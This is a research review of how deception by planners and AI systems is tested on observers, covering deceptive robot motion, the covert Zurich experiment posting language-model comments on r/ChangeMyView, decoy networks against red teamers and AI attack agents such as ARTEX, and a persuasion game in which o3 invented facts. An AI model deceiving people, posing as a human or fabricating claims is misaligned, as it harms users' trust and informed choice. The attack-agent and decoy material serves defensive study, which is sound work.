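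Other planners try to influence what the target believes or does. The planner in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) predicts how likely the observer will think each goal is, and can exaggerate progress towards a false goal or keep several goals plausible. In *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025), the deceiver alters sensors, on a limited budget, to lead a robot to a decoy. Both planners must assume something about how the target turns evidence into beliefs or movements, an assumption the detection bound doesn't need.

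Low divergence guarantees only that the target treats the deceiver much as it would treat an honest agent, not that it trusts either one. A firm that dismissed every pilot after one flight would have a false alarm rate of 100% and a missed detection rate of zero. These rates sum to 1, which satisfies the bound, but the deceptive pilot still loses his job. An enemy who doesn't mind attacking innocent convoys can likewise attack every convoy.

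That can still support a claim about efficacy if we know how the target treats honest agents. At a divergence of 0.1, the probability of any reaction can differ by at most √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. Suppose Ben goes out for a parcel on 90% of the evenings when he gets a genuine message that one has arrived. If Ann's false message, taken together with everything else Ben knew at the time, had a divergence of 0.1 from genuine ones, he would go out at least about 68% of the time.

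Ann could measure the 90% without deceiving Ben or asking his permission to lie, which avoids the consent problem. The divergence is harder to calculate. Karabag and colleagues can do it because they specify every probability in their environment, but nobody knows those probabilities for messages between flatmates. Ben also knows whether he has ordered anything. If he hasn't, even a perfect copy of a genuine message may have a large divergence from what he would expect to receive that evening.

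## Tests on recruited people who watch robots and routes

Unlike a formula that leaves out the path already travelled, a person can take into account that a convoy drove past the airport. Several groups have therefore shown deceptive routes to recruited people and asked them where the traveller was going, although these people are still stand-ins for the intended target.

### People as designers of deceptive motion

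In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) first looked at how people would deceive. They gave six local volunteers and a professional animator a drawing tool and eleven scenes in which a robot, shown as a disc, had to reach one of two or three goals. For each scene, the volunteers drew an ordinary path, which was always a straight line, and then a deceptive one.

In the scenes with two goals, 67% of the six volunteers' deceptive paths exaggerated a movement towards the wrong goal before turning to the right one. Many of these circled the wrong goal first, which some volunteers called hovering. Another 14% switched back and forth between the goals, 7% went straight to the wrong goal and then on to the right one, and about 5% stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. Six people are too few to show how common each strategy is, but the researchers could compare a planner's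 paths with theirs.

The planner assumes an observer much like Masters and Sardina's, which rates each goal by its cost difference, regardless of how the robot reached its current position. Cost here is the square of the robot's speed, summed over the journey.

To exaggerate, the planner starts with the straight path and bends it a little at a time, lowering the total probability of the true goal over the journey. It stops when no small change helps, so it may miss a better path with a very different shape. To be ambiguous, it keeps the probabilities of the two most likely goals as close as it can. To switch, it raises the probability of each goal in turn.

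### What observers guessed

Dragan and colleagues then recruited 240 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 234 who answered a control question correctly. Each person watched one clip of the disc following the straight path, the planner's exaggerated path, the animator's path or a volunteer's hovering path. The clip stopped early, midway or late along the path. The person then guessed which of two goals the disc was heading for and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

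All three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight one, except in the late clip of the planner's path, from which 65% of people identified the true goal. The planner makes smooth curves, and a smooth curve has to start turning back early. The hovering path, a volunteer's idea, still worked at that stage, but the planner could not produce it. A test against the planner's own observer model would not have shown that the volunteer's path was better.

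Another 313 people each saw an exaggerated, ambiguous or switching path up to one of six points. The model correctly predicted that exaggeration would mislead people most. Ambiguity came second and switching third. But exaggerated and ambiguous paths misled more people than predicted, and switching paths misled fewer. Many people who saw the disc move straight up the middle were sure it was heading for one side. The model could therefore pick the best of the three strategies but not predict a success rate.

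The result also held when 120 people judged which of two bottles a robot arm was reaching for. The formula leaves out some of the reasoning they described in their comments. When the arm began to turn back towards the true goal, some people explained the movement away, for example as an adjustment of the hand's angle. A few others guessed correctly from the start because they misunderstood how the arm worked.

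Twelve people played a game in person in which they tried to grab whichever bottle the robot was reaching for before the robot got it. The robot moved honestly in two practice rounds and then made a feint. Afterwards, seven people thought it had deceived them on purpose, three thought the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. On average, people trusted the robot less after the feint. This was the only one of the experiments in which a false belief could lead to a wrong action, but Dragan and colleagues report the ratings, not how many people reached for the wrong bottle.

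### Six rounds with the same robot

The last experiment tested repeated deception. Each of 51 people watched six journeys up to the halfway point, guessed the goal, and then saw where the disc went. In the first round, the exaggerated path misled everybody and the ambiguous one misled about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggeration had become much less effective, and the ambiguous path did significantly better. If there are only two goals and the robot always points to the wrong one, an attentive person soon learns to choose the other.

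A third group saw a mixture of lies and honest movements. Dragan and colleagues treated each round as a game in which the robot either lies or tells the truth and the person either trusts it or doesn't. The person should always distrust a robot that always lies and always trust one that never does. The robot's best policy is to lie half the time at random, because then neither trusting nor distrusting it gives the person an advantage. The researchers had it lie in the first round, when nobody expects deception, and choose at random after that.

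This mixture misled people more often overall than either of the other strategies, though part of its lead may be luck. The policy averages 3.5 lies in six rounds, but the robot lied in four (rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6), so a person who always trusted it would have been wrong slightly more often than expected. But people did keep believing the robot's lies in later rounds, which they had largely stopped doing when it lied every time.

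### Rankings that change with the map

In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu tested their planner against two older methods, Dragan's exaggeration and Masters and Sardina's strategy of going to a false goal first. Their planner also exaggerates, but it uses linear programming, which finds the best solution overall rather than stopping at a path that small changes can't improve.

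In the first study, 320 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each saw part of one route on a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles and two goals. The researchers predicted that their planner and the false-goal strategy would mislead more people than Dragan's method or the shortest path, and this is what happened. Their planner caused about twice as many wrong guesses as Dragan's and ten times as many as the shortest path. (The degrees of freedom in the published analysis fit three methods and 240 people, so the overall test seems to leave out one of the four methods.)

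The second study had 240 people, a different map and four possible goals. The researchers expected their planner to beat both other methods in this study. It clearly beat the false-goal strategy, but was not significantly better than Dragan's method at causing wrong first guesses or at making people confident in them. It did better than Dragan's method only when people also named their second most likely goal and the researchers counted the answers in which neither guess was the true goal.

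The human ranking therefore matched the predictions fully on one map and partly on the other. Dragan's method fell behind only on the first map, and the false-goal strategy only on the second. Each study used a single map, and Savas and colleagues chose both maps to expose weaknesses they expected in the competing methods. Recruiting more people makes the result for a map more certain, but finding out which planner is better in general would require testing on more maps.

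The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Masters and Sardina. On the second map, their rule for choosing a false goal produced the same route as the shortest path, so people judged an honest route. The study also left out their best strategy, which is to head for the tipping point while avoiding truthful locations.

### Observers who expect a trick

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) warned 69 participants that the traveller might try to hide its destination. Each participant saw 38 partial routes, chosen at random from 480, and estimated how likely each destination was. The routes covered 40 maps with three or five destinations and stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of the journey.

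Some of the travellers were honest, while others moved ambiguously or irrationally, meaning that they made little progress towards any destination. Overall, the deceptive routes made it harder for people to identify the true destination, even though they expected a trick. But on maps with three destinations, people who had seen 75% of an ambiguous route did better than people who had seen 75% of an honest one, by less than 3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attributed this difference mostly to noise.

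Early in the journey, even the honest traveller misled people on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants saw it heading for one place and suspected it was going to another. That is plausible, but their measure could produce the same result without any suspicion. It subtracts the probability a person gives to the true destination from the highest probability they give to a false one. If someone who is guessing assigns 50%, 30% and 20% to three destinations at random, the score is −20 when the true destination gets the 50%, +20 when it gets the 30%, and +30 when it gets the 20%, which averages +10. Participants' accuracy was in fact close to chance after a quarter of the route.

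The experiment had no unwarned group, so it did not separate the effects of suspicion from those of guesswork. It shows that these routes can mislead people who expect deception, but not how much the warning protected them.

### When a robot starts to look suspicious

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided when to ask for a guess. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (King's College London, Monash University and Bar-Ilan University, 2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues let the observers decide when to act. They recruited 30 people online and asked each to watch 15 videos as a security guard would. Participants could press "Safe" to end the video or "Suspicious" to alert security. After pressing "Suspicious", they could press "Stop" to halt the robot or vehicle.

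The videos came from three settings. In a warehouse, robots might steal boxes, and in a hospital, they might sabotage a scanner by touching it. In a delivery network, three chemicals could together make an explosive if they reached the same place. The deceptive plans followed what the researchers call the shoe-tying algorithm, after film detectives who stop to tie a shoelace while following somebody:

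1. Find the cheapest plan for reaching the real goal and carry out half of it.
2. Pick a random state that isn't a goal, and go there as if it were one.
3. Repeat until the real goal is within the radius of maximum probability, where Masters and Sardina's observer would identify it anyway.
4. Go to the real goal.

The method needs no goal recogniser. It relies on the idea that movement can look purposeful even if nobody knows its purpose. The researchers compared the method with loitering near a dangerous goal, with a plan that keeps a safe goal and a dangerous one about equally likely, and with direct routes to either kind of goal.

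| Behaviour | Pressed "Suspicious" | Pressed "Stop" | Average steps before "Suspicious" | Average distance from a dangerous goal at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Shoe-tying | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Two goals equally likely | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 14.6 |

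The detours delayed suspicion but rarely prevented it. Participants stopped 79% of the shoe-tying plans and 81% of the plans that went directly to a dangerous goal. In terms of the detection bound, their false-alarm and miss rates add up to 34% for shoe-tying and 32% for the direct approach.

The shoe-tying plans lasted nearly twice as many steps as the direct approach before anyone became suspicious, but many of those steps were detours, so distance is the more useful measure. The shoe-tying plans got about three steps closer to a dangerous goal before a participant pressed the button, and the plans with two equally likely goals did about as well. Masters and colleagues report that these two kinds of plan together got significantly closer than the others. However, some of the paper's p-values don't match their test statistics. For the overall effect of behaviour on distance, the paper reports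 a p-value below 0.001, but its test statistic gives about 0.009, which is weaker evidence but still significant.

Loitering kept people undecided the longest, with about eight actions between "Suspicious" and "Stop", compared with about four for shoe-tying. Masters and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using a loitering decoy to hold a guard's attention while a second agent goes to the real goal.

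### How the task shapes the answer

Most of these experiments force people to answer. With two goals, somebody who has no idea will be wrong half the time. If a share *f* of people believe the wrong goal is the true one and a share *u* have no idea, the share of wrong answers is *f* + *u*/2. The ambiguous path in Dragan's repeated game misled about half of the participants overall, which could happen even if nobody held a false belief. Forced guessing therefore makes a planner look more effective than it is, especially one that only hides its goal. The confidence ratings in Dragan's and Savas's studies, the probability estimates in Liu's, and comparison with an honest path all help separate false beliefs from guesses.

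Giving people a list of goals probably has the opposite effect. A participant who sees the disc avoid one of two goals can work out the answer by elimination, whereas a real observer may never have thought of the true goal. None of the studies compared people who had a list with people who didn't. Dragan and colleagues tried some scenes with three goals, and Liu's and Savas's studies both varied the number of goals, but participants still had a list in every case.

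Asking people to guess also makes them pay attention, which helps a deceiver whose exaggerated movement works only if somebody notices it and hurts one who hopes to pass unnoticed. The security task comes closest to ordinary watching because participants could wait, but they still knew they were looking for something bad.

Low stakes can bias the result in either direction. Careless people guess wrongly more often, which makes the planner look more effective unless they are equally careless about the honest path. Dragan and colleagues removed people who failed a control question, and in the bottle game they gave a higher score for a faster grab. Liu's participants earned four dollars and spent about 18 seconds on each route, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to spot a deception can have far worse consequences outside the laboratory. In the security task, participants faced no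 penalty for a needless stop, whereas a real guard has to explain halting an innocent delivery. The lack of a penalty encouraged participants to press the button and made the plans look less effective.

Warning participants about deception should usually lower its measured efficacy, because people then discount what they see. In the security study, participants heard that some robots might have been manipulated, and four in five videos showed a plan aimed at a dangerous goal. Anyone who noticed the pattern had good reason to suspect every robot. Most real guards see almost only honest behaviour, so they would probably be slower to react.

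Even without a warning, participants may work out what an experiment is about and change their behaviour accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone asked where a curving disc is going may suspect a trick because the question would otherwise be too easy. Dragan and colleagues and Savas and colleagues reduced this risk by showing each person only one clip in their main comparisons, and the two honest practice rounds in the bottle game served a similar purpose. The direct way to measure the effect of a warning is to give it to a random half of the participants and show everyone the same behaviour. None of these studies did this, but researchers working on decoy computer networks have done it with professional hackers.

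### People who don't know they are in an experiment

Researchers can avoid warnings and most demand effects by not telling people about the experiment. A University of Zurich team did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team used several accounts to post replies written by language models, without disclosing that a machine wrote them. The Decoder reports 1,783 such comments. The system was designed to change opinions, so it was not strictly a deception planner, but it relied on members falsely believing they were arguing with a person.

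Some of the accounts also claimed invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes a post by the forum's moderators, who said these identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. iAfrica reports that the instructions to the models also included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

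The team measured success by how often a reply led someone to mark their view as changed. In a draft of the findings, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments.

This experiment has advantages over the laboratory studies as a test on naive targets, because the members held their own opinions, answered only if they wanted to, and had no warning. But their silence is weak evidence that they believed they were talking to a person, since someone who suspected a machine might have stopped reading. The experiment also can't show how much the deception added to the persuasion, because it included no comparable comments labeled with their source.

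The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and told the members in April 2025. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without asking first, instead of just observing them. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method avoids the objection, but the people who wrote the posts never see the replies, so it can't measure whether they would change their minds.

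Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called it wrong both morally and legally. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. Gilbert had asked earlier whether the forum's members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Her worry about the forum also applies to research, because people who have learned of one secret experiment are no longer naive targets for the next.

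The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics commission thought the risks were minimal, the findings were important, and suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, but it gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

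404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" before it began and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the figure of three to six times comes from a draft that no journal has reviewed. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities.

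Researchers can sometimes study people without asking them first. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions:

- The risk is no greater than in daily life.
- No other method can answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the lack of consent.
- The researchers inform people as soon as possible afterwards, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

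Research within a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, in this case the moderators. Hurst would have required their permission and a debriefing. She thought the false trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she might not have foreseen it.

Getting permission from a community's representatives partly solves the consent problem for deception planners, because the people who will meet the deception don't have to be warned about it. Suppose a hospital allows a delivery robot to head for one lift and then turn to another, while a camera records which way visitors step to avoid it. The risk is about the same as with any delivery robot, and staff can explain the test at the exit and delete the recording of anyone who objects. A test that used a fake trauma therapist, or one that made a guard stop what looked like sabotage,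 would be much harder to justify.

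## Decoy networks tested on professional hackers and AI agents

Intruders attack computer networks every day, so defenders have plenty of real targets for deception. But defenders can't enrol intruders in an experiment, put half of them in a comparison group or ask them afterwards what they believed. Researchers have therefore tested defensive deception on simulated attackers, hired professionals and, since late 2024, AI agents that attack networks by themselves.

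A honeypot is a computer or service that exists only to attract intruders. A decoy is a simpler fake that sits among the real machines on a network, and a honeytoken is a fake password or key. Nobody should have a legitimate reason to touch any of them, so any contact warns the defender as well as wasting the intruder's time.

Usually a network designer places decoys in advance, where an intruder is likely to find them. A planner can help by using a target model to predict where the intruder would go under each arrangement. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a planner that also responds during the attack.

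### A thief and some automatic doors

In one example, a thief wants to steal a diamond from a showroom with automatic doors. He thinks one door opens at random whenever he enters a room, but a hidden defender chooses the door and tries to lead him into a trap. On a computer network, the defender might choose which password an intruder finds.

The target model contains the thief's map, his goals and a rule for how he chooses what to do:

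*probability of an action ∝ e^(κ × value of the action to the thief)*

He usually picks better actions over worse ones, and *κ* sets how reliably he picks the best. The planner looks for the choice of doors that gives him the lowest expected reward.

If the doors keep opening in ways that suit the defender, the thief may become suspicious, so Cates and colleagues limit the number of steps in which the defender can interfere. They assume that the thief initially gives equal weight to two hypotheses. The first is that the doors work as he thought. The second is that he doesn't understand the building at all, so each step is equally likely to take him anywhere. The limit, *K*, is the length of the shortest series of events that would make the second hypothesis more likely than the first.

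This estimate can be very optimistic, although Cates and colleagues call it pessimistic. Suppose a room has three doors and the showroom has 20 possible positions. Each time the same door opens, the probability of that event is 1/3 under the thief's original hypothesis that the doors are random, and 1/20 under the alternative. Ten repeats in a row would make him more confident that the doors are random, so he would never become suspicious. The same seems to be true of the experiments, in which case the defender's only limit was the 15-step cap that the researchers set to keep the calculation short.

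A real thief would probably consider a third hypothesis, that somebody is controlling this door. If he gave it a 1% chance at first, five openings in a row would raise that chance to about 71%, because they are 3⁵ = 243 times as likely if the door is rigged as if it is random.

In simulations on small grids and similar problems, the planner lowered the attacker's expected reward in almost every case it could solve. On a nine-by-nine grid, for example, the reward fell from 0.83 to 0.24. But the planner calculated these rewards with its own model of the attacker, so they show only that the plans work against that model.

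### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) tested decoys on more than 130 red teamers, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. The researchers recruited them through companies in several US states. On average, participants had about eight years' experience in computer security and four in breaking into networks.

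Each participant worked alone for a day on a private copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. About half the participants also had 50 decoys on their network. These responded almost like real machines when a participant scanned the network, but every attempt to break into a decoy failed.

The researchers also varied what they told participants. The instructions for about half of them included the sentence "There may be deception on the network." Within each half, some participants had decoys on their network and some didn't, which made four groups. The researchers planned to compare the groups on the first day, before changing the conditions on the second.

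Participants played a group of skilled attackers who had already got into a company's network and wanted to learn as much as possible about it. The researchers measured progress from keystrokes, screen recordings, network traffic, alerts from the decoys and participants' own reports. They didn't hide files for participants to find, as hacking competitions do, because that would have changed the participants' goals.

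*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 123 participants, after excluding 16 mostly because of problems with two sessions. The table shows three of its measures. The "known attack" is a widely publicised attack that worked on several of the real machines.

| Decoys on the network | Told of possible deception | People | Average break-ins reported | Average alerts for the known attack on real machines | People who took valuable files |
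|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 (26%) |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 (14%) |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 (13%) |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 (7%) |

Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer break-ins and caused significantly fewer of these alerts. The difference in stolen files narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant. Participants who faced decoys also typed commands aimed at fewer real machines, about 23 on average compared with 32 without decoys.

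The decoys seem to have worked mainly by dilution. Half of the machines on these networks were decoys, and 52% of the commands that included a machine's address were aimed at decoys, which is about what one would expect if participants couldn't tell the two apart. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that participant also mistook several real machines for decoys.

Decoys also gave the defender an early warning. Every attacker who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

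The statistics have some weaknesses. The researchers tested many measures and left out non-significant comparisons between groups for lack of space. They put everyone in a session into the same group when they could, so something peculiar to one session could affect much of a group. Some p-values are wrong. For example, the paper gives p = 0.0034 for a test statistic that corresponds to about 0.034. But the decoys' effects were in the same direction on so many measures that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

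### The effect of decoys and the effect of a warning

The four groups make it possible to compare warned and unwarned people facing the same deception, which the robot and route studies did not do. They also make it possible to measure the effect of a warning when no deception is present.

When the network had no decoys, warned participants reported fewer break-ins than unwarned ones (4.8 against 8.4) and fewer of them took files, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some participants blamed decoys that weren't there. One wrote that "this network was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false leads.

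The researchers conclude that deception with decoys still works on people who know it may be in use, and that a warning may even make it more effective. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, because warned participants with decoys made less progress than those with neither decoys nor a warning.

The evidence that warnings help the defender is more ambiguous. Warned participants set off more decoy alerts in total (19,668 on average, against 12,090), which the researchers interpret as wasted effort. But only 11 warned participants tried to log on to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones, which the researchers interpret as slower progress. The number would also fall if the warning had made people better at avoiding decoys. The researchers doubt this because warned participants kept setting off other alerts all day, but the two explanations are hard to separate when either more or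 less contact with decoys can count in favour of the warning.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of believing that decoys exist, because the researchers could randomly assign a warning but couldn't control what participants believed. In Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' preliminary analysis, participants' belief in deception averaged 3.60 out of 5 with decoys and 2.19 without. It averaged 3.21 with the warning and 2.58 without, a difference that wasn't significant. The decoys therefore seem to have raised suspicion more than the warning did. A more specific warning might have had a larger effect, and in an earlier pilot study, people told there were decoys were slower to start attacking.

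### How hired attackers differ from real ones

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues chose red teamers as the closest available group to criminal and state attackers, and acknowledge that nobody knows how well the results carry over. Red teamers have similar skills and tools to these attackers, which makes them much better stand-ins than students, but their situation was quite different.

Most participants usually worked in groups of two or three for one or two weeks, but in this study each worked alone for a single day. A team with more time would have more chances to notice that attacks on certain machines never work, so the study may overstate how long decoys remain convincing.

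A red teamer also loses little by getting caught. A criminal might be more careful and so touch fewer decoys, or might give up at the first sign of trouble and attack another company. A state attacker who needs information from a particular network can't switch targets as easily, and may have the resources to study commercial decoys in advance.

Even the unwarned participants had a clue, because their contracts said the exercise would measure how well defensive software worked on a simulated network. An intruder in a real company has no such document, though a skilled one may expect decoys anyway.

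The researchers argue that their results may be a lower limit on what decoys can do, because they tested simple decoys and more elaborate ones let an intruder appear to succeed. That is plausible as far as the choice of decoy is concerned, but the short time and lack of consequences in the tests could have made even the simple decoys look more effective than they would be in practice.

*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) simulates attackers with settings chosen to mirror the warned participants in the Tularosa study, and 97% of the simulated attackers engage with the deception. This shows that the model can reproduce a pattern in the study, but it isn't a new test of how real attackers behave.

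### AI agents that attack networks

An AI attack agent is a language model with tools for exploring and attacking computers. Christian's 2004 thesis assumes that there is no group of target agents to deceive, but that assumption no longer holds for these agents. If attackers use a program that defenders can also obtain, defenders can run the intended target in a laboratory as often as they like.

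In an early test in *Perry* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them (ten for each of three decoy strategies). This is weak evidence that the decoys prevented theft, because if they had no effect, both thefts would still fall among the ten trials without decoys about 6% of the time. The agent also spent about 90% of its commands on decoys, which is the stronger result.

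Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, asked whether decoys add anything to ordinary security. He built a small records service with a page that leaked a working key, and ran a small language model against it 60 times, 20 in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the records | Runs in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
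| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page shows a fake key that exposes whoever uses it | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to prevent every theft, and the fake key helped only by identifying the attacker. Without the middle condition, the fake key would seem to have prevented the thefts. Perry's published comparison has no equivalent condition, so it can't separate these effects.

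Ghifiardi also ran two exploratory tests that show how much placement and the type of user matter. In one, a larger model went directly to a genuine leaked key and ignored the decoys beside it. In the other, an agent doing a legitimate job had the right key in its instructions but used a fake one and lost its access. If companies use AI agents for ordinary work, contact with a decoy will be less reliable evidence of an attack.

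### A planner tested on an attacker from the field

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a more ambitious defence. Before an attack, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents study a web application's code, predict where an attacker will look, and design fake pages and passwords. During the attack, a fixed program detects any visitor who uses one of these fakes or attacks one of the predicted places. It then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

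One of their attackers was also Claude Opus 4.8. The other was ARTEX, an attack program released publicly in July 2026, which ran on a DeepSeek model in these tests. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX in real intrusions by late August. The table shows the results with the planned fakes and with the isolated copy. Each task ran once per condition.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised without the defence | Compromised with it | Attack worked only on the copy |
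|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The new tasks matter most, because Roh and colleagues had used observations of Opus 4.8 on the original tasks to design the defence. On 15 of the 20 new tasks, ARTEX compromised the application without the defence but not with it, and the reverse never happened. If the defence made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 16,000 times. In the second row, nine of the 40 defended tasks had no valid run, mostly because ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool, but none of the recorded invalid runs compromised the application.

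These figures measure protection better than they measure deception. Once the program moves an attacker to the copy, the real application is safe even if the attacker knows it is looking at a copy. Reports of fake secrets as genuine are better evidence that an attacker held a false belief. With a second version of the defence included, ARTEX made such a report in 30 of 110 valid runs, or 27%. In five of those reports, it correctly called something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs.

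Roh and colleagues didn't compare their defence with one that simply blocks an attacker after detection, so the added benefit of sending the attacker to a copy is unknown. They mention another system, AgentTrap, which puts fakes beside a real weakness that attackers can still reach. It lowered attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. The tasks differed, but this suggests that much of the protection in Roh's experiments came from cutting off access to the real application.

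### What repeated runs can establish

AI agents meet several of the conditions that Hodges and Dewar set for validating a model. A researcher can record everything an agent does, collect plenty of data and use the same version of the software throughout. Each run can also be the agent's first encounter with the decoy. Ghifiardi, for example, started every session with a new conversation, so the agent couldn't remember the fake key from the session before.

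However, AI agents don't automatically start each task fresh. ARTEX kept a database between tasks, and in 147 of the 176 runs that Roh and colleagues recorded, its tools returned information about other tasks. In 22 runs, this included an earlier attack on the same weakness. The main result remained significant without the tasks affected by these repeats, but information from other tasks could still have influenced it. Roh and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition, so they didn't measure how much an agent's results vary from run to run.

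The larger difficulty is that AI attack programs change quickly. ARTEX's author withdrew it in October 2026, three months after releasing it, though existing copies still work. Attackers can also replace the language model inside such a program. A decoy's success rate against one version is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against the next, particularly if the decoy contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the attacker. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

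The same model can also behave very differently with another prompt. According to *Say Shibboleth*, an attack agent called Rouxii identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, but in 19% without them. *Rouxii* (2026) concludes that the effect of deception on an AI attacker depends sharply on what the attacker knows about deception. These results don't contradict Tularosa, where the warning was one vague sentence. Roh's experiment can't show how much a warning helped, because all its agents were told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, with or without the defence.

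An agent's performance also depends on its tools. Roh and colleagues cut ARTEX off from the internet and disabled its web search to contain it and prevent cheating. A real attacker could let it look up an unfamiliar system, which might help it find a weakness or recognise a decoy.

Finally, an agent may realise it is in a test. In seven of Roh's runs, an agent that had broken in could see names that distinguished the copy from the real application. In many runs, the links to decoys also carried a label containing the word "artex". An agent that notices such clues might avoid the bait, or take risks it would not take in a real attack. Removing the clues would help, as would comparing the laboratory runs with records of the same program in real intrusions. If ARTEX explores a company's network much as it explores the test applications, the laboratory results are more likely to apply to real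 attacks.

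## One persuasion task tried on a bot, on role-players and on people with their own views

Moore and colleagues tried one persuasion task on three kinds of target: a scripted bot, people playing the bot's part, and people who could follow their own opinions. The persuader was either a person or o3, a language model from OpenAI. Using all three targets lets readers check whether results with a scripted target carry over to people.

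### Two facts that win and two that lose

In the game, called MindGames, the persuader and the target discuss three proposals on a topic such as AI policy, school lunches or the development of the Moon. Each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect each of three things, which in the AI scenario are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the target knows five. The persuader has eight messages of up to 300 characters to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

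The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things. The bot gives a proposal one point for every known effect that it welcomes and takes one away for every known effect that it doesn't. It chooses the proposal with the most points, and in a tie it keeps its earlier choice. A program generated games that met three conditions:

- With its five facts, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want.
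- With two particular facts added, it prefers the persuader's proposal.
- With all nine facts, it prefers the remaining proposal.

In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. These scores fit the example:

| What the persuader has disclosed so far | A | B | C | Bot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (a tie) |
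| C also decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B also increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to praise A, criticise C and keep quiet about B. Once the bot has both facts about B, the persuader can't win, because nothing can remove them.

Guessing rarely works. If a persuader discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of including both helpful facts and neither harmful one is:

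*(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]*

This is highest at *n* = 6, where it is 7.5%.

### How close the game comes to deception planning

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced the game in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* and write that they prevented persuaders from giving the bot false information. A persuader can still mislead the bot by leaving things out. A bot that chooses A falsely believes that A suits it best, and acts on that belief as the persuader wants. The persuader's task is therefore a form of deception planning, although Christian's planner could also lie. The bot also resembles his target model, since it has fixed goals, incomplete knowledge and complete trust in what it hears.

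One difference is that the deception doesn't always harm the target. In the example, A is worth 1 point and C is worth 0 when all the facts are counted. The bot ends up better off than if nobody had spoken to it, though worse off than if it had learned everything.

The experiments with people let o3 deceive by making things up, which the bot experiment didn't allow. It did so in several of the dialogues that Moore and colleagues publish. It told one person that 2% of an ocean energy project's revenue would help restore kelp beds and coral, and another that dietitians had helped draft a plan for school lunches. The information in the game covers only whether something increases, decreases or stays the same, so o3 must have invented these details.

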